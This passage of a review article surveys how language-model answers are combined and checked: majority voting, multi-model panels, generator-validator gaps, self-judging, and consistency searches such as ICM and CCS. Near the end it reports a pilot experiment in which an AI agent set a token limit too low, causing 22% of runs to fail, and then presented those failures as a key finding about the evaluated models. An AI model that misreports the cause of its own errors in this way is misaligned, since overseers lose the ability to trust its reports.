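Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain why agreement failed as a signal in Bahuguna's experiment. This can only be part of the explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. The index also doesn't measure whether the model considered other candidates within each chain of thought.

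### How little voting adds to strong models

Voting can correct few errors when a model is right nearly every time. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models the American law school admission test, which has five options per question, and collected five answers per question from each model. Six were large models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1. On a recent 77-question test, each of these six gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of questions, and voting changed its score by at most two questions.

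A larger set of 1,037 older questions gave similar results. The six models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and voting added 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points to their accuracy. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did so on only 35% and 45% of the questions, and voting added 3.9 and 4.9 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, voting corrected 98 wrong first answers but replaced 58 right ones with wrong ones.

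Ku concludes that the strong models typically repeat their errors in all five samples, so voting cannot correct those errors. The larger test only partly supports this. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and voting corrected 18 of them without making any right answer wrong. Alibaba's QwQ-32B fits Ku's conclusion better, since voting reduced its errors by only four, from about 57. A small gain in accuracy can therefore mean either that a model repeats its mistakes or that it makes very few.

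### Agreement produced by the order of the options

Samples can also agree for reasons unrelated to the content of the answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. On the same GPQA-Diamond questions, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with its most common answer, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 mini. The most common answer was right 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52% of the time for GPT-4.1 mini. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time.

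Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions to test whether the models were agreeing on an answer or on a letter. Voting accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The vote went to the same answer in every ordering on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose the letter D only about 15% or 16% of the time, instead of the expected 25%, regardless of which answer was there.

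The falls in accuracy are uncertain because there were so few questions. The changes in the chosen answers are harder to dismiss, because a model can choose the same answer almost every time under one ordering of the options and a different answer under another. A model that picked the answer most consistent with its other claims should not have changed its choice when only the options' letters changed.

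Ku found no such effect. Shuffling the options of the 1,037 law school questions changed no model's accuracy by more than one percentage point, and the strongest models rarely changed their answers. All eight models reasoned at length, whereas most of Ding's samples came from prompts that did not ask for reasoning. The law school questions were also much easier for the larger models, so the two studies do not establish whether reasoning removed the effect.

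Agreement was still useful in Ding's data for deciding when to stop sampling. A program that stopped once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples without making more errors. Agreement predicted which answer would win the vote, though not whether that answer was right.

### Whether different models correct one another

A vote among several models should help if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

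The 15 models averaged about 75% on their own, and the majority vote beat 11 of them, so someone who picked a model at random would usually have done better with the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true if the user already knows which model is best.

They also point out that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the group collectively knew the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

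Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a panel of four models from different developers. Each model solved a problem once without seeing the others' work. The panel's most common answer then determined which of twelve samples from one of the models, Qwen3-235B, to return. Liu compared this method with an ordinary vote over the same twelve samples. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level mathematics problems.

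| Benchmark | Vote over one model's samples | Choice by the panel | All four models gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

The AIME result was 17 problems against 11, and the gain on GPQA-Diamond was not statistically significant. The panel might also have won because its other members were better at these problems than Qwen3-235B. To test this, Liu compared panels of distinct models with repeated samples from one model, keeping the number of answers and the average accuracy the same. The panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024. The average correlation between errors was 0.47 for models from different families, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.68 for samples from one model.

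Liu also gives a formula for the mistakes that no vote among the models can detect. Suppose each question has one especially attractive wrong answer, and a model that errs chooses it with probability $s$. For a panel of $M$ models,

$$P(\text{all agree on a wrong answer}) = s^M \times P(\text{all } M \text{ are wrong})$$

If all four models are wrong on 40% of questions, they agree on a wrong answer on 0.5⁴ × 40% = 2.5% of questions when $s$ is 0.5, and on about 26% when $s$ is 0.9. The benefit of a panel therefore depends heavily on whether questions in a subject have one obvious wrong answer or many scattered ones.

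The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Liu's baseline was repeated sampling from one model, whereas the Colombian study compared the vote with whichever model turned out to be best. Liu accepts that voting does not beat the strongest member of a panel when the members are very unequal, and the models' accuracy on the Colombian questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. A long calculation can also produce many different wrong answers, while a legal question with four options has only three.

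Estimates of how often models share errors vary for similar reasons. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. That percentage is out of all those questions, including the ones Llama answered correctly, whereas the Colombian figure of 87% covers only models that were wrong. Ding likewise considered only questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 such questions, compared with about five expected from the options each tends to choose.

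Better models may be less useful for correcting one another's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even across developers. Errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

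Choosing models for their differences modestly improves the results of voting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine, but the differences were mostly around one question in a hundred. On the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because more of their votes ended without a winning answer.

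The remaining shared errors often look like reasonable answers. Liu examined the science questions to which all four models gave the same wrong answer and found that the models had applied a common convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit. In the Colombian study, models regularly chose a specific, plausible option over "none of the above" or "both". All 15 models got a question about the composition of the Colombian Congress wrong, where the correct answer was that none of the options applied.

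## How models judge between candidate answers

A majority vote only counts answers, so it cannot pick out a correct answer that few samples contain. A model can also judge the candidates itself, by rating each one or by reading them all and choosing one. This improves on a vote only if the model can recognise correct answers that it rarely writes.

### The generator-validator gap

A language model can score a candidate answer in two ways. As a generator, it assigns the answer a probability as a continuation of the question. As a validator, it judges whether a given answer to the question is correct, and its score is the probability it assigns to "True" or "Yes". The generator-validator gap is the difference between the answers a model tends to give and the answers it rates as correct.

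Some of this gap is harmless. If helium and oganesson are both correct answers to a question, a good validator should rate both highly, but *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that a model is unlikely to write them equally often. The probability of writing an answer depends on how common it is as well as whether it is correct. Wrong answers can be more probable than correct ones, partly because they are short, generic and close to the wording of the prompt.

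A model's answers and ratings contradict each other only when it writes one answer but would rate an incompatible one higher. For example, a model might name Lindbergh as the first to fly the Atlantic non-stop, then rate "Alcock and Brown" higher than "Lindbergh".

### Correct answers that never appear in the samples

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model can recognise but does not express. They measure knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and counting the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

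$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs for the question $q$, $a$ is a correct answer, $\tilde{a}$ is an incorrect one, and $S$ is the score. A perfect ranking gives a $K$ of 1, and a random one gives about 0.5.

The researchers put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the true one if it was missing. They then scored every candidate in three ways: by the probability that the model would write it, by the model's own rating, and with a probe that read the model's activations as it processed the question and candidate together.

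One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. Google's Gemma 2 9B produced these scores:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Model's rating | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
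| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of writing an answer ranks three of these pairs correctly, the rating ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. Gemma would therefore usually write "BMW", even though its activations contained enough information to rank both correct answers higher.

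The models' ratings ranked answers better than the probabilities did for every model and type of question, and the probe did better still. On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than the $K$ of the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was only 14% for the Llama model but 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. Counting only cases where the true answer also had a probability below 1% reduced this to 7.2%.

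The 9% is about one in six of the questions with no correct sample. A random ranking would put the true answer first that often if each question had about five wrong candidates. With 1,000 samples on obscure facts, most questions probably had many more.

A more serious limit is that the probe, not the model, produces the ranking. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on separate questions, with answers labelled right or wrong. The result shows that the model's activations contain evidence about a candidate answer once someone supplies that answer. It does not show that the model uses this evidence when generating an answer, and the "BMW" example suggests that it often doesn't.

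Using the probe to choose an answer from the 1,000 samples brought only a small gain.

| How the program chose the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

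The low scores have two causes. For more than half of the questions, no sampled answer was correct, so no judge could have picked one. When there was a correct sample, the probe still chose it only about half the time. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that in some of these cases the model had merely guessed the right answer once or twice and lacked the information to recognise it afterwards.

Rewording the question is a simpler way to look for facts a model has not expressed. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) repeated questions using 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings. They call a confident wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if the model answers correctly in any of these versions, and a "confabulation" if it never does. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took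 on the ark. People tend to answer two, although they know it was Noah's ark.

For a typical semantic illusion, only 17% of the paraphrases led to the correct answer with a Gemma model and 13% with a Llama model. A vote over the paraphrases would therefore usually keep the error. A model can also pass the test by chance, because one correct guess is enough. If it had a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time, 30 independent attempts would give it a 79% chance of at least one correct answer.

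Whether a gap appears may depend on how often the fact occurred in the model's training data. *The Future of Facts* (2026) used invented facts to control this frequency and found a robust gap only within a certain range. An earlier experiment with a Qwen model found no gap on ordinary factual questions. *The Future of Facts* attributes that result to how often those facts occurred in training, rather than to a general absence of the gap for facts.

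### Confidence in incompatible answers

In the bus example, Gemma rated both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" at 98%, although at most one of them can be right. It rated each answer separately, so nothing kept the ratings consistent with each other.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) attributes such ratings partly to "suggestibility". When a model has little information about a topic, seeing a claim in the prompt can itself raise the model's confidence in that claim. In the paper's example, a model that knows nothing about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in another conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

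Their method, DINCO, corrects for this by dividing each confidence by the total:

$$f_{\text{corrected}}(c) = \frac{f(c)}{\max\left(1, \sum_{c'} f(c')\right)}$$

Here $f(c)$ is the model's stated confidence in claim $c$, and the sum covers $c$ and its rivals. The confidences in the two birth years add up to 1.2, so each becomes 0.6 / 1.2, or 50%. If the total is below 1, the formula leaves the confidences unchanged, because the true answer may be missing from the list. The model generates the rival answers itself. A separate model reduces the weight of any that repeat one another or do not contradict the main claim, so that "NYC" and "New York City" do not count as two rivals.

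To test for suggestibility, the researchers had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. If the model simply gave low ratings when it lacked the correct answer, its total confidence should have been lower on the questions it got wrong. Some of those totals were near 0, but others were so high that both the mean and the median were higher than for the questions it got right. The model tended to accept more answers that were incompatible with each other when it lacked the correct one.

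On the same questions, the answer Qwen was most likely to write matched the one it rated highest in only 592 of 1,000 cases. This measures the generator-validator gap directly, but it may overstate the disagreement. Qwen rated many answers close to 100%, so a tiny difference could decide which one ranked highest.

Because generation and validation often disagree, DINCO averages the corrected confidence with the share of samples that give the same answer. On two sets of short factual questions, its calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) was 0.077 and 0.092 lower than that of the best alternative. With ten calls to the model, it also beat a confidence score based on agreement among 100 samples.

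Dividing each confidence rating by the total of the ratings makes them more consistent with one another, but a program has to do the arithmetic. The correction also does little to help choose an answer, because the higher of two ratings stays higher. Both ratings can also still be too high, as when two birth years get 50% each but the person was born in a third year, 1977.

### Choosing among complete responses

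For longer problems, a model can judge whole solutions instead of short answers. Xinyun Chen and colleagues proposed an early method, universal self-consistency, in 2023. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having the model read all the sampled solutions and choose the most coherent one. The model is therefore told to do something close to searching for the most self-consistent answer. But it has to judge coherence itself, and it could mistake fluent writing for a consistent argument.

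Another approach is to check each solution for correctness. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested this on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, in three steps:

1. The model writes 200 solutions to a problem.
2. It checks each solution many times in separate conversations. Each time, it rewrites the solution as a formal proof, looks for errors and gives a verdict of right or wrong. The average verdict is the solution's score.
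3. If the top scores are within 5 percentage points and the solutions disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs, finds where they diverge and decides which is right at that point. It repeats each comparison 100 times.

The table shows how many problems each method solved. LiveBench is a set of mathematics and reasoning tests.

| Test | One solution | Vote over 200 | Scores only | Scores and comparisons |
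|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Scoring solutions one at a time beat the vote on three tests and lost narrowly on MATH, where the model scored too leniently and the three best solutions to a problem averaged nearly 90%. Comparing solutions directly closed that gap. Eric Zhao and colleagues explain that models often overlook an error when they have to search a whole solution, but can identify it if told where to look. When two solutions disagree, the point where they diverge shows where to look, because at least one of them must go wrong after it.

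Judging has its clearest advantage over voting when the correct answer is rare. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions answered 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so a vote would have chosen 1. The checks gave the correct solution a score of 98% and every solution that answered 1 a score of 36% or less.

On problems with at least one correct solution, the method became more accurate as the number of solutions grew, even though each wrong solution is another chance for the judge to give a mistaken high score. A larger set is more likely to include a correct solution with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. Voting did not benefit from more solutions on AIME, where a vote over 10,000 was as accurate as one over 50.

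The search took a lot of computation. The experiments on how accuracy grew used 10,000 checks per problem, 50 for each of 200 solutions. The table also reports only a single run, and the AIME result rests on a difference of four problems. Still, the same model wrote and judged the solutions, so it was evidently better at recognising good solutions than its most frequent answers would suggest.

A model's ability to solve problems can differ from its ability to judge solutions. *UQ* (2025), which concerns unsolved questions, compared how accurately models answer difficult questions with how accurately they judge another model's answers. Models were more accurate at judging, and the gap tended to be wider for more capable models, though the trend was noisy. OpenAI's o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at judging answers but not at producing them.

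### Training a model to combine solutions

Wenting Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and produce a final answer. They told the model that any, all or none of the solutions might be correct, and asked it to fix mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct final answers.

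Each of the four test sets has 30 competition problems. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. All the methods in the table used solutions written by the original Qwen3-1.7B.

| Test | One solution | Vote over eight | Untrained model reads eight | Trained model reads eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% |
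| HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% |

Without training, the small model did worse by reading the solutions than a vote did on the two AIME tests, and slightly better on the harder HMMT tests. The same was true with solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-8B. After training, the small model beat the vote on every test with both sets of solutions. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, it led by about one point on AIME and four to eight on HMMT. Each test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points, and the consistent lead across tests is more convincing than the size of any single difference.

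The trained model improved most on majority voting when the most common answer had few votes. When nearly all the solutions agreed, the two did about equally well. A useful judge should behave roughly this way, since a large majority is usually right on these problems and there is more room to improve on the vote when fewer solutions agree.

How well the model learned this depended on its training examples. The researchers called a set of candidate answers "hard" if its most common answer was wrong. Training only on hard sets, or on all the available sets, most of which were easy, barely helped. Combining the hard sets with a moderate number of easy ones worked much better. A model trained mostly on easy sets can get nearly all its rewards by choosing the most common answer, while one trained only on hard sets seldom gets any reward.

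Poor candidates can also mislead a model that reads them. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the eight solutions without long reasoning, a vote among them scored 18.1% on AIME 2024, and the trained model, which read them, scored 30.0%. But the original model scored 50.9% on its own when it reasoned at length. The weak solutions therefore seem to have lowered the trained model's score, unless it had less room to reason in this test.

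When solutions involved long reasoning, choosing the one that a separate, specialised 72-billion-parameter model scored highest was usually less accurate than voting. However, this method was more accurate than voting on all four tests when the solutions were weak.

The order of the candidates may also cause errors when a prompt contains eight long solutions, as it did for the lettered options that Ding shuffled. A vote gives the same result in any order. Checking each solution in a separate conversation avoids the problem, as does comparing solutions in pairs if the model sees each pair in both orders.

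A design from Google Cloud researchers shows how a system can run several lines of reasoning at once and combine them without a vote. Kankariya and Arık (2026), in *PoTRE*, give each problem to four processes:

- A debate, in which a verifier criticises a proposer's answer for up to five rounds.
- A team that plans, carries out and checks a solution.
- A batch of independent samples, from which the system chooses one.
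- A single chain of thought.

For questions with short answers, a final model compares the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting how often each one appears. With Gemini 3 Flash, the system scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles, nearly double the model's score without the system. In the researchers' analysis of these puzzles, the batch of samples solved 14% of the tasks that all the other processes missed, and a majority vote would have discarded those answers.

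In PoTRE, leaving out processes poorly suited to a subject cut the number of tokens by up to 85% and raised accuracy, because the extra candidates had interfered with the final step. PoTRE is a research system, and Google's commercial products may combine parallel reasoning differently.

### How a first answer affects a later choice

A judge should assess an answer the same way whether or not it wrote that answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model can see its own earlier choice.

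The researchers mainly used Google's Gemma 3 12B and 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options. After the model had answered, a second message gave it advice supposedly from another language model and invited it to choose again. The researchers had made up the adviser, so they could decide whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and how accurate it was said to be. In half of the conditions the model could still see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

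Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first choice was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When an adviser disagreed, these rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%, respectively. When the adviser gave no answer and the first choice was visible, Gemma never changed its answer.

Some of the changes in the hidden condition came from random sampling, so not all of them reflect real reconsideration. The model's confidence is clearer evidence. Showing Gemma its first choice raised its confidence in that choice by about 21 percentage points, although the choice contained no new information about the city.

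To test whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and sometimes displayed the wrong number as its earlier answer. Gemma changed its answer in 74.5% of trials when the displayed answer was wrong and in 8.8% when it was right, so it was evidently using the question as well. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though some of the advice in those trials may have supported that answer.

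Gemma's two answers agreed more often when it was shown its first choice. This self-consistency between answers came from the first answer's presence in the text, not from better grounds for either answer.

Opposing advice had the reverse effect and moved Gemma too far. Suppose the model has confidence $c$ in its first choice, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

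$$\frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees, the probability that the model's answer is right is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%, so the model should keep it. In general, it should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When its first choice was hidden, Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence.

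| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching is justified below a confidence of | Gemma switched more than half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma changed many of its answers when an adviser disagreed, even when the adviser was 50% accurate on two-option questions, which is no better than chance. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, compared with 1.1 times for supporting advice. Gemma therefore neither simply favoured agreement nor weighed the two answers by the evidence.

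The larger Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an answer they could see. All of these models are now old, so part of the result may be out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged had largely disappeared in the newer models, but they favoured their own output more strongly than older models did when acting as judges.

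Such a preference matters more when a model has to compare its work with someone else's than when every candidate comes from the same model, as in a search over its own samples. The research organisation Epoch AI tests this kind of judgement on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

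These observations come from realistic tasks rather than a controlled comparison like Kumaran's, so they do not isolate the effect of seeing a first attempt. But an example from an earlier round of the tests shows how a model can keep a plausible conclusion that conflicts with facts it already has. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own settings had caused them.

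## Searching for a set of answers that agree with one another

A judge that compares the candidate answers to one question can miss that one of them contradicts the answer to another question. Suppose a model is asked who first flew the Atlantic non-stop, and gives "Lindbergh" a probability of 0.7 and "Alcock and Brown" 0.3. Asked when Alcock and Brown made their non-stop flight, it gives 1919 a probability of 0.95 and 1929 0.05. If it answers each question separately, it will usually say "Lindbergh" and "1919", which cannot both be right because Lindbergh made his flight in 1927.

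Two pairs of answers are consistent. "Lindbergh" with "1929" scores 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and "Alcock and Brown" with "1919" scores 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. A program that picks the highest-scoring consistent pair would choose Alcock and Brown, although the model gives that answer a lower probability on its own. The same search can also keep a wrong answer. If the model gave 1929 a probability of 0.8, the Lindbergh pair would score higher, at 0.56 to 0.06.

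### Early methods

In 2022, Jung and colleagues introduced maieutic prompting for true-or-false questions. The model explains why a statement would be true and why it would be false, then does the same for each explanation, producing a tree of claims. A solver then searches for the set of true-or-false labels that best fits the model's confidence in the claims and the logical relations between them.

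ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues published the same year, works on a batch of questions. A language model proposes several answers to each question, a second model estimates which answers contradict or support each other, and a solver picks the best combination. In both methods, the language model generates the candidates and a separate program compares them.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), by Burns and colleagues (2022), looks for consistency in a model's activations instead of its text. It takes a claim followed by "Yes" and the same claim followed by "No", and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that make this quantity small:

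$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory statements. The second term stops the probe from giving both statements a probability of 0.5. The training uses no correct answers, so the probe can satisfy both terms with any clear yes-or-no property of the claims. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that CCS can sort statements by whether they agree with a character in the prompt.

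### Internal Coherence Maximization, step by step

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method that also asks whether the answers to different questions help to predict one another. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) starts with a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and searches for a set of true-or-false labels for them. It gives a set of labels $D$ the score

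$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. To compute each probability, the program gives a pretrained model all the other claims with their labels and measures how much probability the model assigns to $y_i$ coming next. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. It is high when the labels all seem to follow one rule that the model can detect, such as "true means the arithmetic is right".

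If every claim were labelled "true", the labels would also be easy to predict. $I(D)$ therefore counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled "true". The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50, which makes this penalty small. If the count includes each contradictory pair in both orders, as the formula implies, a contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, and making one label about 4% more probable offsets that. The method therefore relies on a separate step to repair contradictions.

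The search runs as follows:

1. Pick about eight claims, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label. Claims that could contradict a labelled one are much more likely to come up.
3. Give the claim the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims and take the one with the highest score, provided it improves on the current labels.
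5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it has gone up, keep the new labels. If it has changed by $\Delta \leq 0$, keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$ and otherwise restore the old ones.

Keeping some worse sets lets the search escape from a poor start. $T$ is the temperature of the search, not of the model's text sampling. It starts at 10, when the program has a 37% chance of keeping a set that scores 10 points lower. By the thousandth step, $T$ has fallen to about 1.3 and that chance is about 1 in 2,500.

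One of the maths problems shows how the repair works. Arnel has ten equal boxes of pencils. He keeps ten pencils and gives eight to each of five friends. Solution A adds the ten he kept to the 40 he gave away and gets five pencils per box. Solution B leaves out those ten and gets four. Suppose B was randomly labelled "true" at the start, and that, given the other labels, the model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. For simplicity, suppose also that these probabilities stay fixed and no other label changes.

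| Label for A | Label for B | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | −73.4, including 2 points for the contradiction |
| True | False | −29.0 |
| False | True | −140.7 |
| False | False | −98.3 |

Before the program looked at A, the wrong label on B contributed −60.2 to the score. Adding "true" for A without correcting B would lower the score by 13.2 points, and even at the highest temperature the program would keep that change only 27% of the time. The wrong label on B could therefore have blocked the correct label on A. The repair step also changes B to "false", which raises the score by 31.2 points, so the program keeps both labels.

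### Results, and a preference the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pretrained Llama 3.1 models with no post-training. They trained each model on the labels ICM had found and measured its accuracy on new examples. The tasks were to judge solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and to decide which of two responses was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). Guessing would score about 50% on most of these tasks.

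| Task | Direct answers, no examples | CCS | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on people's or correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (people's) |

ICM nearly matched the correct labels on the first two tasks and beat the human labels on the third. Each of those human labels came from one annotator, while the test used the majority view of four, so ICM's lead partly reflects the noise in one person's judgment. On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%.

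The researchers also used a faster variant to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then used those labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic model did the scoring.

To find a case where the method should fail, Wen and colleagues invented someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Each pair had one poem with the word and one without, and the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on the sun would be consistent, but the model does not associate the sun with quality, so nothing leads the search to them. ICM can find only a rule that the model already associates with the task.

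### What the examples contribute without a search

A pretrained model given no examples may not infer the task correctly. Any list of labelled claims shows it the format and the subject, even if the labels are bad. Some of ICM's gain over direct answers could come from that alone.

Wen and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this explanation by comparing ICM's labels with equally accurate sets whose mistakes were placed at random. ICM's labels always worked substantially better as examples. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own concept of a correct answer more closely. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, so the search could recover from a bad start. Removing the check for contradictions made little difference on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always led the search to give every example the same label.

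Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, used the same tasks to measure how much a model gains from examples with random labels, which these tests do not show. On GSM8K, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, to 61%. Correct labels raised it to about 68%. So more than half of the improvement came from seeing examples, and better labels could add only about 7 points. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of the best result with correct labels. Across the tasks, random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between no examples and many correct ones.

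A simple procedure closed 83% to 100% of the gap. In each round, the model labels some claims, a program resolves contradictions by keeping the answer with the highest confidence, and the resulting labels become examples for the next round. This procedure still uses consistency, and feeding labels back in may indirectly increase mutual predictability. But it doesn't search through alternative sets of labels, which suggests that ICM's elaborate search contributed little on these tasks.

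ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA may be inflated, because its check for contradictions on that benchmark used the correct labels to decide which answers belonged together. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government, and the wrong answers include London and St Petersburg. The check required all the wrong answers to have the same label, so a model that labelled London "false" because it is a capital could also label St Petersburg "false" without any information about St Petersburg.

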